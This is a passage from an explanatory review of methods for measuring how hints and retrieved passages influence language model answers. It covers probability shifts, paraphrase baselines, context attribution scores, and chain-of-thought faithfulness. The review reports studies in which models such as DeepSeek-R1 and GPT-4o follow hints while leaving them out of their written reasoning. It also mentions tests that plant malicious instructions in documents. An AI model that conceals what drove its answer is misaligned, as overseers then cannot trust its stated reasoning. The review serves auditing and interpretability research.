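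Preemption can also hide an influence completely, no matter how many times the model is run. If reading "Paris" in the document blocks recall, and each process succeeds 98% of the time, the distribution of answers is the same with or without the document.

### Would any edit have moved the answer?

Adding a hint changes the prompt's wording and length as well as its information, and such incidental changes can matter a lot. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) show that a trivial rewording of a question about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great raised one model's rate of "Yes" from 87.0% to 94.8%. That is a shift of 1.0 in log-odds, nearly half the size of the professor's effect in the example.

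A significance test alone does not solve this problem. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample replies to two prompts. They score how similar in meaning the replies to the original prompt are to each other and to the replies to the second prompt. They then shuffle the replies between the two sets many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. The method works on free text and needs no access to probabilities. But it tests whether the two prompts produce the same distribution of replies, so with enough samples it could flag a harmless rewording. It may also detect a change in the explanation when the answer's probability has not changed.

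Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compare each edit with a paraphrase. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%. The paraphrase has to change a similar share of the text, because larger edits flip more answers. Running the same prompt repeatedly is not a sufficient control, because it measures only sampling noise. When they reanalysed a medical study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded that noise, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

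They also found that probability measures can detect effects that barely change how often the answer flips. Changing the gender in short biographies to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but the answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did when the biographies were paraphrased.

For the professor's hint, a suitable comparison would have four steps:

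1. Reword the question several times without the hint, and record the log-odds of A each time.
2. Add a sentence that favours no option but matches the hint in length and position, such as a remark that a professor has read the question.
3. Replace that sentence with the hint.
4. For each question, subtract the log-odds in step 2 from those in step 3. Test whether the average difference is above zero and whether it is large compared with the spread in step 1.

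The neutral sentence matters because a hint adds text, whereas a paraphrase replaces it. Yang and colleagues used an irrelevant added sentence as their second baseline. Log-odds work well here because they show the direction of a shift. Rewordings push the answer in both directions, so their effects partly cancel out across questions, while the hint should push towards A each time. KL divergence is never negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Even between two batches of 50 answers to the same two-option question, it will average about 0.02 nats when neither answer is rare, which is more than the hint's 0.014.

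For a single question, Acharyya and colleagues use the smallest gap between the tested prompt and any acceptable rewording. If A's probability ranges from 96% to 99% across rewordings of the temple-mound question, the gap to the tested prompt's 99.8% is only 0.8 points. Telling 99% from 99.8% takes about 1,460 runs per condition by the earlier formula. Trying more rewordings also makes the test less likely to detect a real effect. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning can also inflate the baseline, making it too strict.

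### Rewording the hint

Rewording the hint can help show whether its content or its wording influences the model. If several phrasings of the professor's opinion shift the answer's probability equally, the content is probably responsible. If only one phrasing shifts it, the effect may come from the wording.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the professor had more effect than the friend or the dog, whose effects were nearly identical. Changing the hint to "the answer is not (X)" reversed the shift, to −3.1 in the Qwen model and −1.5 in Gemma. The models were therefore responding to what the hint claimed, not just to the mention of an option. The source's stated accuracy mattered much less. Raising it from 5% to 95% increased the shift by only 1.5 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma, compared with 5.9 for an ideal reasoner. Even a source with a stated accuracy of zero moved the models towards its answer.

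De Marez and colleagues separated the social framing from the suggested answer. Stating that the user was a professor, without suggesting an answer, flipped fewer than 1% of answers. Endorsing a wrong answer flipped between 17% and 55%, depending on the framing.

The wording of a challenge can still affect the results. Huang and Zhang paraphrased all their challenges and repeated the experiment on 80 new questions. The models again ranked differently depending on whether the challenge stated the opposite view or merely disputed the answer. The exact phrasing mattered more for disputes than for stated opinions. A study that uses only one version of each hint could therefore mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of content.

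### Comparing probability shifts with explanations

Researchers can also use the size of a probability shift to check a model's explanations. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and recorded whether the model's explanation mentioned the new word. For each insertion they measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. They then calculated how strongly that distance correlated with mentions, since faithful explanations should mention influential words more often than irrelevant ones.

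This changed the results for Llama 2 70B. On a set of common-sense questions, its explanations left out the inserted word in 24% of flips, the lowest rate on any of the three datasets. But the correlation was just 0.08, because the explanations tended to repeat much of the question, whether or not those words mattered. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations left the word out in 29% of flips, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

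The ceiling affects this score as well. The professor's hint has a total variation distance of 0.018, so it counts as almost irrelevant under this score, and an explanation that credits the professor would tend to lower the correlation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on 75 models, found that a simpler score without token probabilities explained most of the variance in the original score. Probabilities may therefore add less when ranking models than the first study suggested.

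In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole concepts, such as a patient's symptoms or a job candidate's gender. They used a second model to rewrite each question, changing or removing one concept. They then collected 50 full replies, including the reasoning, to each version and defined the concept's effect as the KL divergence between the answer distributions. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it, while they always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

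Fifty replies would be far too few to detect the effect of the professor's hint, because the model would probably give about one answer other than A without the hint and none with it. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by pooling questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset. Pooling could show that professors' opinions generally influence a model, but the estimate for the temple-mound question would then depend heavily on the other questions.

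The results of Guo and colleagues suggest pooling across hints on the same question instead. The effect of a hint varied widely between questions, but where a hint from one source had a strong effect, hints from the others tended to as well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.89. Predicting a source's effect on a question from the effects of the other two cut the error by a factor of three to four, compared with using the source's average effect alone. But when the model already answers a question correctly almost every time, none of the three hints can raise that rate much.

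## What do context attribution scores show when the model already knows the answer?

An experimenter can test a single hint by removing it, but a search tool may put fifty passages into a prompt, and a user may want to know which of them the answer came from. *Context attribution* methods score each passage by how much it contributed to the response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task in *ContextCite*. The main methods remove passages from the prompt and calculate how probable the model's original response would then have been. They can therefore detect changes in probability even when the answer stays the same. But if the model already knows the answer, removing a passage may not make the response any less probable, and the passage then gets no credit.

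### How the methods score a passage

*Leave-one-out* removes one passage at a time. For a question Q, a context C, a response R and a passage sᵢ, the score is

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

If removing the document about France lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 1%, the document scores ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5. A passage whose removal doesn't change the probability scores 0.

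The method needs one run of the model on the full prompt and another with each passage removed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) makes it more than 300 times faster with a set of shortcuts. It reuses the stored computation for the text before the removed passage, which saves about half the work. It removes whole paragraphs first, then scores single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also use a smaller model from the same family for some or all of the scoring. The smaller model's scores correlated strongly with the larger one's, but this shortcut is risky in same-answer cases, because a small model may need a document for a fact that the large model knows. Its score would then overstate how much the large model depends on the document.

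In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues showed in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of model evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method gradually reduces the weight of passages in the model's attention layers and uses derivatives of the response's log-probability to estimate the effect of full removal. Estimating every score to within an error proportional to ε takes on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations if the response is *stable*, which roughly means that the higher-order terms in its dependence on the passages shrink quickly. They also prove that no method using the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor. Their experiment is only a proof of concept, with a one-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, and they note that scoring each passage directly might be faster at that size. The sketch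 estimates the same leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect sketch will return zero for a passage whose true score is zero.

ContextCite removes many sentences at once, keeping or dropping each at random with equal probability. It calculates the log-odds of the original response and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, and uses the fitted weights as the scores. LASSO, the fitting procedure, sets small weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is why 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

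*Shapley values* come from game theory. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context in random order and recording how much each one raises the probability of the response when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φ(sᵢ) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {sᵢ}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of passages, and v(S) is the probability of the response when the context contains only the passages in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out the passage being scored. The number of sets doubles with each added passage, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders in which passages can be added.

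*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches long prompts for the passages that most influence the response. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, splits those in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. Any of the methods above can supply the scores. TracLLM averages only the largest gains, for example the top 20%, because a passage may help only in certain combinations. It also runs several scoring methods and takes each passage's highest score. One of these methods uses the *single-text score*, the probability of the response when the passage is the entire context.

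### Two documents that each suffice

Suppose two documents both say that Paris is the capital of France, and the model did not learn this fact in training. It answers "Paris" with probability 1 if its context includes at least one of the documents, and with probability 0 if it includes neither. The scores below use probabilities instead of their logarithms because the logarithm of 0 is not finite.

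Removing either document leaves the other, so leave-one-out scores both 0. For Shapley values, whichever document is added first raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. An idealised ContextCite would try all four combinations of documents once, predict the probability directly, and not shrink small weights. Its best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where each x is 1 if that document is present and 0 if not, so each document again scores 0.5.

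*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the linear fit's weights equal the *Banzhaf values*, another measure from game theory, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses a similar result to estimate those values quickly. A passage's Banzhaf value is its average gain over all sets of the other passages, with each set counted equally. If k passages all contain the answer, each one adds something only when none of the others is present. That is true of one set in 2ᵏ⁻¹, so the linear fit gives each passage 2^−(k−1). Each passage comes first among the k in 1/k of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k.

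| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Idealised linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two documents, either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two documents, both needed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k documents (two or more), any one is enough | 0 | 1/k | 2^−(k−1) |
| Any number of documents, model already knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten such documents, each gets a Shapley value of 0.1 and a linear-fit weight of 0.002, although each states the answer as clearly as before. ContextCite itself might set weights that small to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear model stops being accurate when many sources repeat the same information.

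The first two rows show a weakness of Shapley values, which are the same whether either document would be enough or both are needed. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first row's numbers, with two identical AI models in place of the documents, to prove that Shapley values do not detect redundancy. That objection is fair if the aim is to find out what could safely be removed. For someone who wants to know where an answer came from, a Shapley value of 0.5 is more useful than a leave-one-out score of 0. Reporting both scores would distinguish the two rows.

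Tests on real models show that leave-one-out can do badly with redundant text. Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction into long documents five times, or added five false passages to a search database, and checked whether each method could find the text behind the wrong answer. Depending on the dataset, 17% to 34% of the passages leave-one-out picked were inserted ones, compared with 68% to 82% for Shapley values and 78% to 98% for TracLLM. The single-text score did nearly as well as TracLLM, and in the instruction tests it took about a hundredth of the time. It likely did well because each inserted text was generally enough to cause the wrong answer by itself.

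In *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), leave-one-out scored duplicated supporting sentences as if they contributed nothing. This is less of a problem if passages rarely repeat each other. On the standard benchmarks, leave-one-out could still be faster and more effective than Shapley values, because it has no sampling noise.

### When the other source is the model's memory

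In the last row of the table, the capital is already stored in the model's weights, so removing documents doesn't remove it. The model answers "Paris" with every combination of documents, including none, so every difference between combinations is zero and so is every score. Averaging the differences in another way cannot change this. TracLLM's adjustment, which relies on the top 20% of a document's gains, restores full credit with up to five redundant documents because those gains are all 1, but here they are all 0. The single-text score gives 1 to every passage, even the sentence about Ottawa. Subtracting the probability of "Paris" with no context brings all of these scores to 0.

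Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds every responsible passage when any one of them is enough to produce the response, provided K is large enough. But their definition of that case requires that the model doesn't give the response when all of those passages are missing. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a model that would give the same response without them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that ContextCite can give a low score to a source that supports a statement when the model already knows the information and does not rely on the context. They say users may find this unintuitive. A low score does not show that the model ignored the context, just as an unchanged answer doesn't in the paired-prompt test. Their introduction, however, treats the absence of any attributed source as the expected sign that an answer came from the model's training.

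Real scores are rarely exactly zero, and their size can depend heavily on whether they are based on log-probabilities or log-odds. In the earlier example, where the memory and the document each add 4 to the log-odds of "Paris", leave-one-out gives the document a score of only 0.018 because it uses log-probabilities. ContextCite predicts log-odds, so its scores could show the document's contribution, provided the two sources' effects add together and neither source blocks the other.

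A positive score can also be misleading, because these methods score the exact wording of the response. If the model borrowed a phrase from the document, removing the document makes that phrase less likely even if the answer stays the same. Scoring only the word "Paris" avoids this, but it treats everything the model wrote before that word as given. Measuring an answer's probability after a chain of thought has the same problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34. The context supplied the birth year, but the method may not attribute the age to any source, because the age follows from what the model has already written.

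### Teaching a model the answer

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) added knowledge to three open models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by fine-tuning them (training them further) on cybersecurity texts. Without any context, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers could then compare the same passages' attribution scores before and after a model learned the material.

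Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. Each question comes with six relevant passages. Three are from the fine-tuning texts, labeled *in-weight*, and three are from a separate collection that the models never saw during fine-tuning, labeled *in-context*. Trinh and colleagues retrieved ten candidates from each collection and kept the top three from each, as rated by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then turned the six shuffled passages into one continuous document, with markers to preserve the labels.

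They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states at the response tokens with those at the context tokens, and divides the credit among the closest matches. They also introduced four measures. In the table, a(·) is the model's accuracy when the prompt contains the passages named in parentheses, and "top k" means the k passages the method scored highest.

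| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Base-model context attribution score (BCS) | √(utility × removal impact), for the model before fine-tuning |
| – utility | [a(top k only) − a(none)] / [a(all) − a(none)] |
| – removal impact | [a(all) − a(all except top k)] / [a(all) − a(none)] |
| Cross-model consistency (CAC) | Agreement between the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks |
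| Attribution preservation score (APS) | 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC) |
| Source separation precision (SSP) | Share of passages that the method labels correctly as in-weight or in-context |

BCS measures whether a method picks useful passages for a model that has not yet studied the material. TracLLM had the best BCS in seven of nine settings. With Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone recovered all of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing them lost only 44% of that gain. The remaining passages evidently contained much of the same information, so redundancy affects this dataset too.

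In the main results from Trinh and colleagues, consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Source separation was close to the chance level of 0.5 for all four methods; the highest was TokenShapley's 0.52 on LLaMA3-8B. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful scores when the model already has the knowledge, and that the scores can't separate the two sources. They also argue that the usual benchmarks, which check whether scores predict the effects of removing text, hide this failure. On one such test, ContextCite's predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.97 with the real effects.

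By the standard formula for this consistency measure, two random orderings of six passages would agree at about 0.3, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. The model's knowledge may not be the only reason consistency is so low. Once Qwen3-8B can answer nearly every question unaided, most of its passages should score close to zero, and small random differences could then decide their order. TokenShapley doesn't score passages by the effect of removing them, and the overall distribution of its scores hardly changed after fine-tuning. Yet its consistency was only 0.42 to 0.46, similar to that of the other methods, so something besides masked removal effects must have reordered its passages. Fine-tuning a second copy of each model on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change when the model learns nothing relevant.

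The score distributions are better evidence that the model's knowledge masks a passage's effect. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted towards lower values, as the last row of the redundancy table predicts. However, Trinh and colleagues' formula for ContextCite uses log-probabilities, whereas the original method uses log-odds. Log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so the ContextCite scores would shrink as the model became more confident, even if the passages still added as much to the log-odds.

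### Effect, support and use

Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what "contributed" means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a response, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies sources that support it. A third meaning is needed when the model would have given the same answer without a source, because it may still have taken the answer from that source.

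| Meaning of "the passage contributed" | Is a score of zero right, if the passage supports an answer the model already knows? |
|---|---|
| Its presence affected this model's output | Yes, if removing it changes nothing |
| It supports the answer | No |
| The model took the answer from it | Unknown |

Trinh and colleagues say they use the contributive definition, but they also expect a passage to keep its score after the model has learned the same fact. These positions conflict because the passage affects the output less once the model knows the fact, so a method that measures this effect should give it a lower score. They justify their expectation by distinguishing the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it carries, but that role is closer to support than to an effect on the output.

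Their practical concern is still reasonable. In their example, a passage correctly says that the function df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knew this, the passage may score close to zero, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence a user needs to check the answer. The system can avoid this by comparing the passage with the answer to measure support separately, without changing the removal score.

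Their source labels show where a passage's information was available, not which source the model used, because a passage counts as in-weight if it came from the fine-tuning texts. The test also includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong. The fine-tuned model therefore needs none of the six passages, including the three it has never seen. A perfectly accurate removal score would be close to zero for both seen and unseen passages, so we should expect a result near 0.5. That result shows that removal scores do not reveal whether a passage was in the training data, which is a different question from whether the model used the passage.

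Trinh and colleagues turn scores into labels using rules that discard the scores' absolute size, which is what changed most clearly when the models learned the material. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divide each positive score by the highest one, so the top passage always gets the in-context label, however small its score. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage gets that label if its share of the total score is at least average.

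*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used labels that come closer to recording whether the model used the context. The researchers took answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They labelled the original claim as coming from the context if the model now reported the false number, and from memory if it kept the original. Depending on the model, they labelled between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims as coming from memory.

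They then tested whether attribution scores could separate the two groups without this edit. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a score correctly orders a random claim from memory and a random claim from context, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite reached 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. Checking whether a passage supports the claim did no better than chance. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without context, and averaged 0.79. But those signals mostly detected what the model knew. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could already make without context, their AUROC fell to 0.65.

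The same experiment also shows that a low removal score can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any context for 220 claims, so deleting the passages would have left those numbers unchanged. But when the passages contained a false number, the model followed them in 191 of the 220 cases. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) reports similar evidence from a classifier trained on internal states, which attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when either memory or context alone would have been enough.

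As with the "Tokyo" document, a model that resists a false passage may still use a true one, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this could make some of their labels wrong. The labels also depended on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims labelled as memory rose from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The model presumably resisted the larger errors more often because they were less plausible, so the test partly measures how plausible the edit is.

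### Could memory count as a removable source?

If an experimenter could remove a model's memory as well as a document, redundancy between the two would look just like redundancy between two documents. The document and the memory would each score 0.5 by either Shapley values or the linear fit, instead of the document scoring 0. Trinh and colleagues' models come close to making this possible, because the original model with the passages has the context but not the new knowledge, a condition that editing a prompt can't create.

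Suppose the passages alone would also have raised the original Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 96.8%, a gain of 43 points, but add nothing after fine-tuning. Their Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 21.5 points, and the knowledge from fine-tuning accounts for the other 21.5. Scores from the fine-tuned model alone would give the passages 0 points.

This would better summarize what each source can do, but it would not show which one the model used. The calculation uses only the accuracy in each of the four conditions, so the passages would get 21.5 points whether the fine-tuned model used them, ignored them, or did some of both. The original Halpern–Pearl test similarly credits a document for what it would have done if the model could not recall the answer.

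The original model also differs from the fine-tuned model in more than the facts it knows. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model reads passages or chooses between options. Trinh and colleagues describe the questions and answers as coming from the training set, so the models may have learned some answers directly instead of working them out from what they had read. When a model learned a fact in its original training, there is no earlier version that lacks only that fact. To create one, an experimenter would have to erase the fact from the weights without damaging related knowledge.

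The experimenter could learn more from the two models by also editing the passages to contain a false answer. If the fine-tuned model gives that answer as often as the original model does, learning the fact has not stopped it from reading its context, even though the passages' removal scores have fallen. If it gives the false answer less often, either it relies more on memory or it reads the false answer and rejects it. Varying the false answer's plausibility would help separate these explanations, since a model that no longer reads the passages should ignore plausible and implausible errors alike.

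## Does the written reasoning change when a hint confirms the answer?

A hint may change the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even when it doesn't change answer probabilities or attribution scores, which both measure effects on the answer. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such changes in every response they collected, including those where the answer stayed the same, which most hint studies leave out.

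### The puzzle experiment

They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles about the order of a few objects. One puzzle describes five birds on a branch, gives clues such as "the hawk is third from the left", and asks which bird is leftmost. They took 281 puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark, and wrote the other 164.

The *baseline* prompt had no hint. In the *subtle* condition, the prompt opened with eight worked examples whose correct option was always (A). In the *weak* condition, the user said they thought the answer was (A) and asked for R1's opinion. In the *strong* condition, a line marked as a developer's note gave (A) as the correct answer.

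Every hint pointed to option A, which was correct for 146 puzzles and wrong for the other 299. Without a hint, R1 solved all but one of the 445 puzzles. In the exception, it put the objects in the right order but didn't name an option. A correct hint therefore almost always agreed with the answer R1 would have given anyway.

| Hint | Mentioned, hint right | Mentioned, hint wrong | Rechecked, hint right | Rechecked, hint wrong |
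|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer is A / not A) | – | – | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Subtle | none found | none found | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Weak | 4.1% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 71.9% |
| Strong | 1.4% | 94.6% | 45.2% | 99.7% |

The right strong hint changed no answers, so its column covers only unchanged answers. With the wrong strong hint, 31 answers switched to A, five responses no longer gave a valid option, and the other 263 answers stayed the same.

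R1 mentioned the wrong strong hint in 283 responses. These were 30 of the 31 switches, two of the five responses without a valid option, and 251 of the 263 unchanged answers (95%). So even when its answer stayed the same, R1 nearly always mentioned a hint that contradicted it and almost never mentioned one that confirmed it.

A response counted as *rechecking* if it contained a phrase such as "double-check" or "alternatively", or if it explored other orders that might fit the clues. Both changes under the strong hint were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study runs several tests. None of the changes under the subtle and weak hints were significant, though the rise to 71.9% with a wrong weak hint came closest, with a corrected p-value of 0.056.

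Cornish and Rogers also expected a right hint to act as a shortcut and make responses shorter, and a wrong one to make them longer. Wrong strong hints changed length most clearly, making responses much longer as R1 rechecked repeatedly. The subtle and weak hints made smaller differences. Length was the only sign that R1 had picked up the pattern of A's in the subtle condition, and Cornish and Rogers say the difference in length could be random noise.

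### What the drop in rechecking shows

They conclude that the correct strong hint influenced R1 even though R1 didn't acknowledge it. The experiment supports this fairly well. The note had the same wording whether it was right or wrong, and without it the two groups of puzzles had nearly the same rechecking rate. Adding the note lowered the rate in one group and raised it in the other, so R1 was responding to whether the note fitted the puzzle. If the note had affected R1 only by making the prompt longer or stranger, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

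The size of the effect is less certain, because we can't tell how much of the 17-point drop came from simply adding a line without a neutral developer's note for comparison.

It's also unclear what kind of influence this was. With or without a hint, R1 usually began by working through the clues, almost always reached the right answer, and then rechecked it. The correct note may therefore have replaced the recheck rather than the original working. In Lewis's terms, the note would then have influenced how the answer came about, even if the clues alone determined what the answer was.

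The drop in rechecking could still matter to an auditor. About 25 fewer of the 146 responses contained a recheck, which did no harm here because R1's first attempt was nearly always right. On harder questions, a model might make a mistake, see a hint that agrees with the mistake, and skip the check that would have caught it. Cornish and Rogers suggest testing whether the pattern holds for more complex tasks.

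The hint changed the text, but the drop in rechecking phrases may not mean that R1 checked less. Cornish and Rogers caution that they observed only what R1 claimed to do, so the difference might be in the wording and not in the underlying computation. A model might write "let me double-check" without doing any new work, or check something without writing about it.

The coding of the responses adds some uncertainty too. Cornish and Rogers read the responses to find the phrases R1 typically used to acknowledge a hint, such as "dev note", then searched for them automatically and reviewed random samples. This search can miss unusual wording. The rechecking category is also broad. When R1 switched to a wrong hinted answer, it often solved the puzzle correctly first and then looked for an arrangement that would make the hint right. This counts as rechecking, so the 99.7% figure may include attempts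 to justify A as well as checks of R1's own answer. Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that rates of acknowledging hints depend on the classifier used to detect them, so they aren't objective properties of a model.

The statistics are sounder. Cornish and Rogers used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. But a two-sided test on the same percentages, with the same correction, still gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the drop from 62.3% to 45.2%. A paired test would have suited the design better, because each puzzle appeared both with and without the hint.

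It is unclear how far the result generalises, since the experiment covered only one model and one kind of puzzle. The puzzles may have been easy for R1 because its training included similar ones. Cornish and Rogers also limited the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, to 4,096 tokens so that they could run it on their own hardware. The prompts fitted in this window, but the reasoning could exceed it. This is more of a concern for the wrong strong hints, which produced the longest responses, than for the right ones.

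### Does a model need to mention a hint it did not need?

R1 may have solved the puzzles from the clues and had no reason to mention a hint that merely agreed with its answer. Its reasoning would then faithfully describe how it reached the answer. Cornish and Rogers argue that even then, R1 had to choose to ignore the hint, so reasoning that leaves out this choice is not fully faithful.

This reply asks too much. A prompt contains many details that play no part in the answer, and an explanation doesn't become false by failing to list them. Ignoring a detail need not involve a choice either. The drop in rechecking is a better response to the objection, because it is evidence that the note did have an effect. But it is a difference between groups of responses, so it can't identify which of the 144 silent responses the note influenced. (Whether leaving out such an influence makes reasoning unfaithful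 is a separate dispute.)

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a simple explanation for why R1 doesn't mention the note. Statements in a chain of thought usually serve some function, and mentioning certain information may not help the model. A wrong note gives R1 a conflict with its own working to resolve, while a correct one leaves nothing to discuss, whether or not R1 relied on it.

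A model can leave a right hint out of its written reasoning even when it needed the hint to find the answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested right and wrong hints on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic problems, with 100 problems in each. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 17 correctly without a hint. When the prompt attributed the right answer to a professor, GPT-4o answered 46 correctly, but only four of its 96 valid responses acknowledged the hint. When the prompt presented the right answer as restricted data, it answered 68 correctly, and three responses acknowledged the hint. The hints must have changed many of these answers from wrong to right.

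Marioriyad and colleagues counted acknowledgments over all valid responses, without separating switched answers from unchanged ones. Their results for Google's Gemini 2 Flash on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, are closer to the same-answer case because the model solved 92% of the problems without a hint. It acknowledged the professor's answer in 2% of responses when that answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. Of the 81 valid responses to wrong hints, 39 acknowledged the hint but only 10 gave a wrong answer, so at least 29 of the 39 acknowledgments came from responses that still answered correctly.

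When the professor gave an arithmetic expression instead of a number, Gemini acknowledged right and wrong hints almost equally often, in about 87% of responses. To use or check such a hint, the model has to work out its value, and it usually does so in writing. This fits the idea that models mention a hint when they need to do something with it.

The contrast doesn't appear in every model. On MATH-500, GPT-4o hardly ever acknowledged a plain professor hint, whether the hint was right (0%) or wrong (1%). The rates exclude responses that broke the required format, and the hints affected how many did. On AIME, 71 of Gemini's responses were valid with a right professor hint, but only 35 with a wrong one.

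### Right and wrong hints when the answer switches

A July 2026 replication ran the hint test of Chen and colleagues on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, with six kinds of hint. It examined only switched answers and excluded questions where the hint pointed to the model's own unhinted answer. It measured faithfulness as the share of switches in which the reasoning both mentioned the hint and relied on it, adjusted for switches that would happen by chance.

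All thirty models were more faithful when they followed wrong hints than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 21 points when the judge model only had to find a mention of the hint.

Part of the gap comes from how the test selects its questions. A correct hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first answered incorrectly, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second attempt without a hint. The test then records a switch to the hinted answer, even though the hint may have had no effect. Excluding every question that a model answered correctly in any of five unhinted attempts still left a median gap of 19 points.

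The sample of right hints was small because strong models make few mistakes on these questions. Most models had between 14 and 63 usable questions on one benchmark and between 11 and 83 on the other. Fable 5 and several other recent models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a brief mention of a hint.

These results and the puzzle experiment make it hard to know what to conclude when a model doesn't mention a correct hint. R1 didn't mention the hint when it changed no answers, but many models also don't mention a correct hint when it probably did change their answer.

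### Length and order

Mentions are therefore a poor guide, but researchers can compare other features of the reasoning with and without a hint. Length is the easiest to measure. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added short pieces of helpful, irrelevant or misleading information to 6,828 science questions. In both models tested, reasoning responses were on average shortest with helpful information and much longer with misleading information. These averages include any responses where the answer changed, but most responses with helpful information must have given the same answer as without it. One model, Qwen3-8B, answered 96.2% of the questions correctly without extra information and 97.1% with the first helpful snippet, so it answered at least 93% correctly both times.

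Shorter reasoning does not always indicate a shortcut, though. Anthropic found that when models used a hint, reasoning that left it out was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In such cases, a model may write a long argument for a conclusion it already has. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with leaked answers in their prompts learned to copy them, but the length of their reasoning changed much as it did in models trained without the leaks. A change in length can show that a hint had some effect, but the hint may have had an effect even if the length stays the same.

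The order in which the reasoning considers the options may also reflect the hint's influence. With the professor's hint, an experimenter could record how often the model discusses Mississippian first, or how often it dismisses Hohokam without giving a reason. Models may go through the options in the order listed, so the experimenter should shuffle the options between runs. The puzzle experiment would not suit this test because its hints always pointed to the first option.

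*Thought Branches* notes that a hint might affect only the early reasoning, such as how the model frames the question, or only the later part, where the model weighs the evidence. Averaging over the whole text could hide either effect.

### When does the reasoning settle on an answer?

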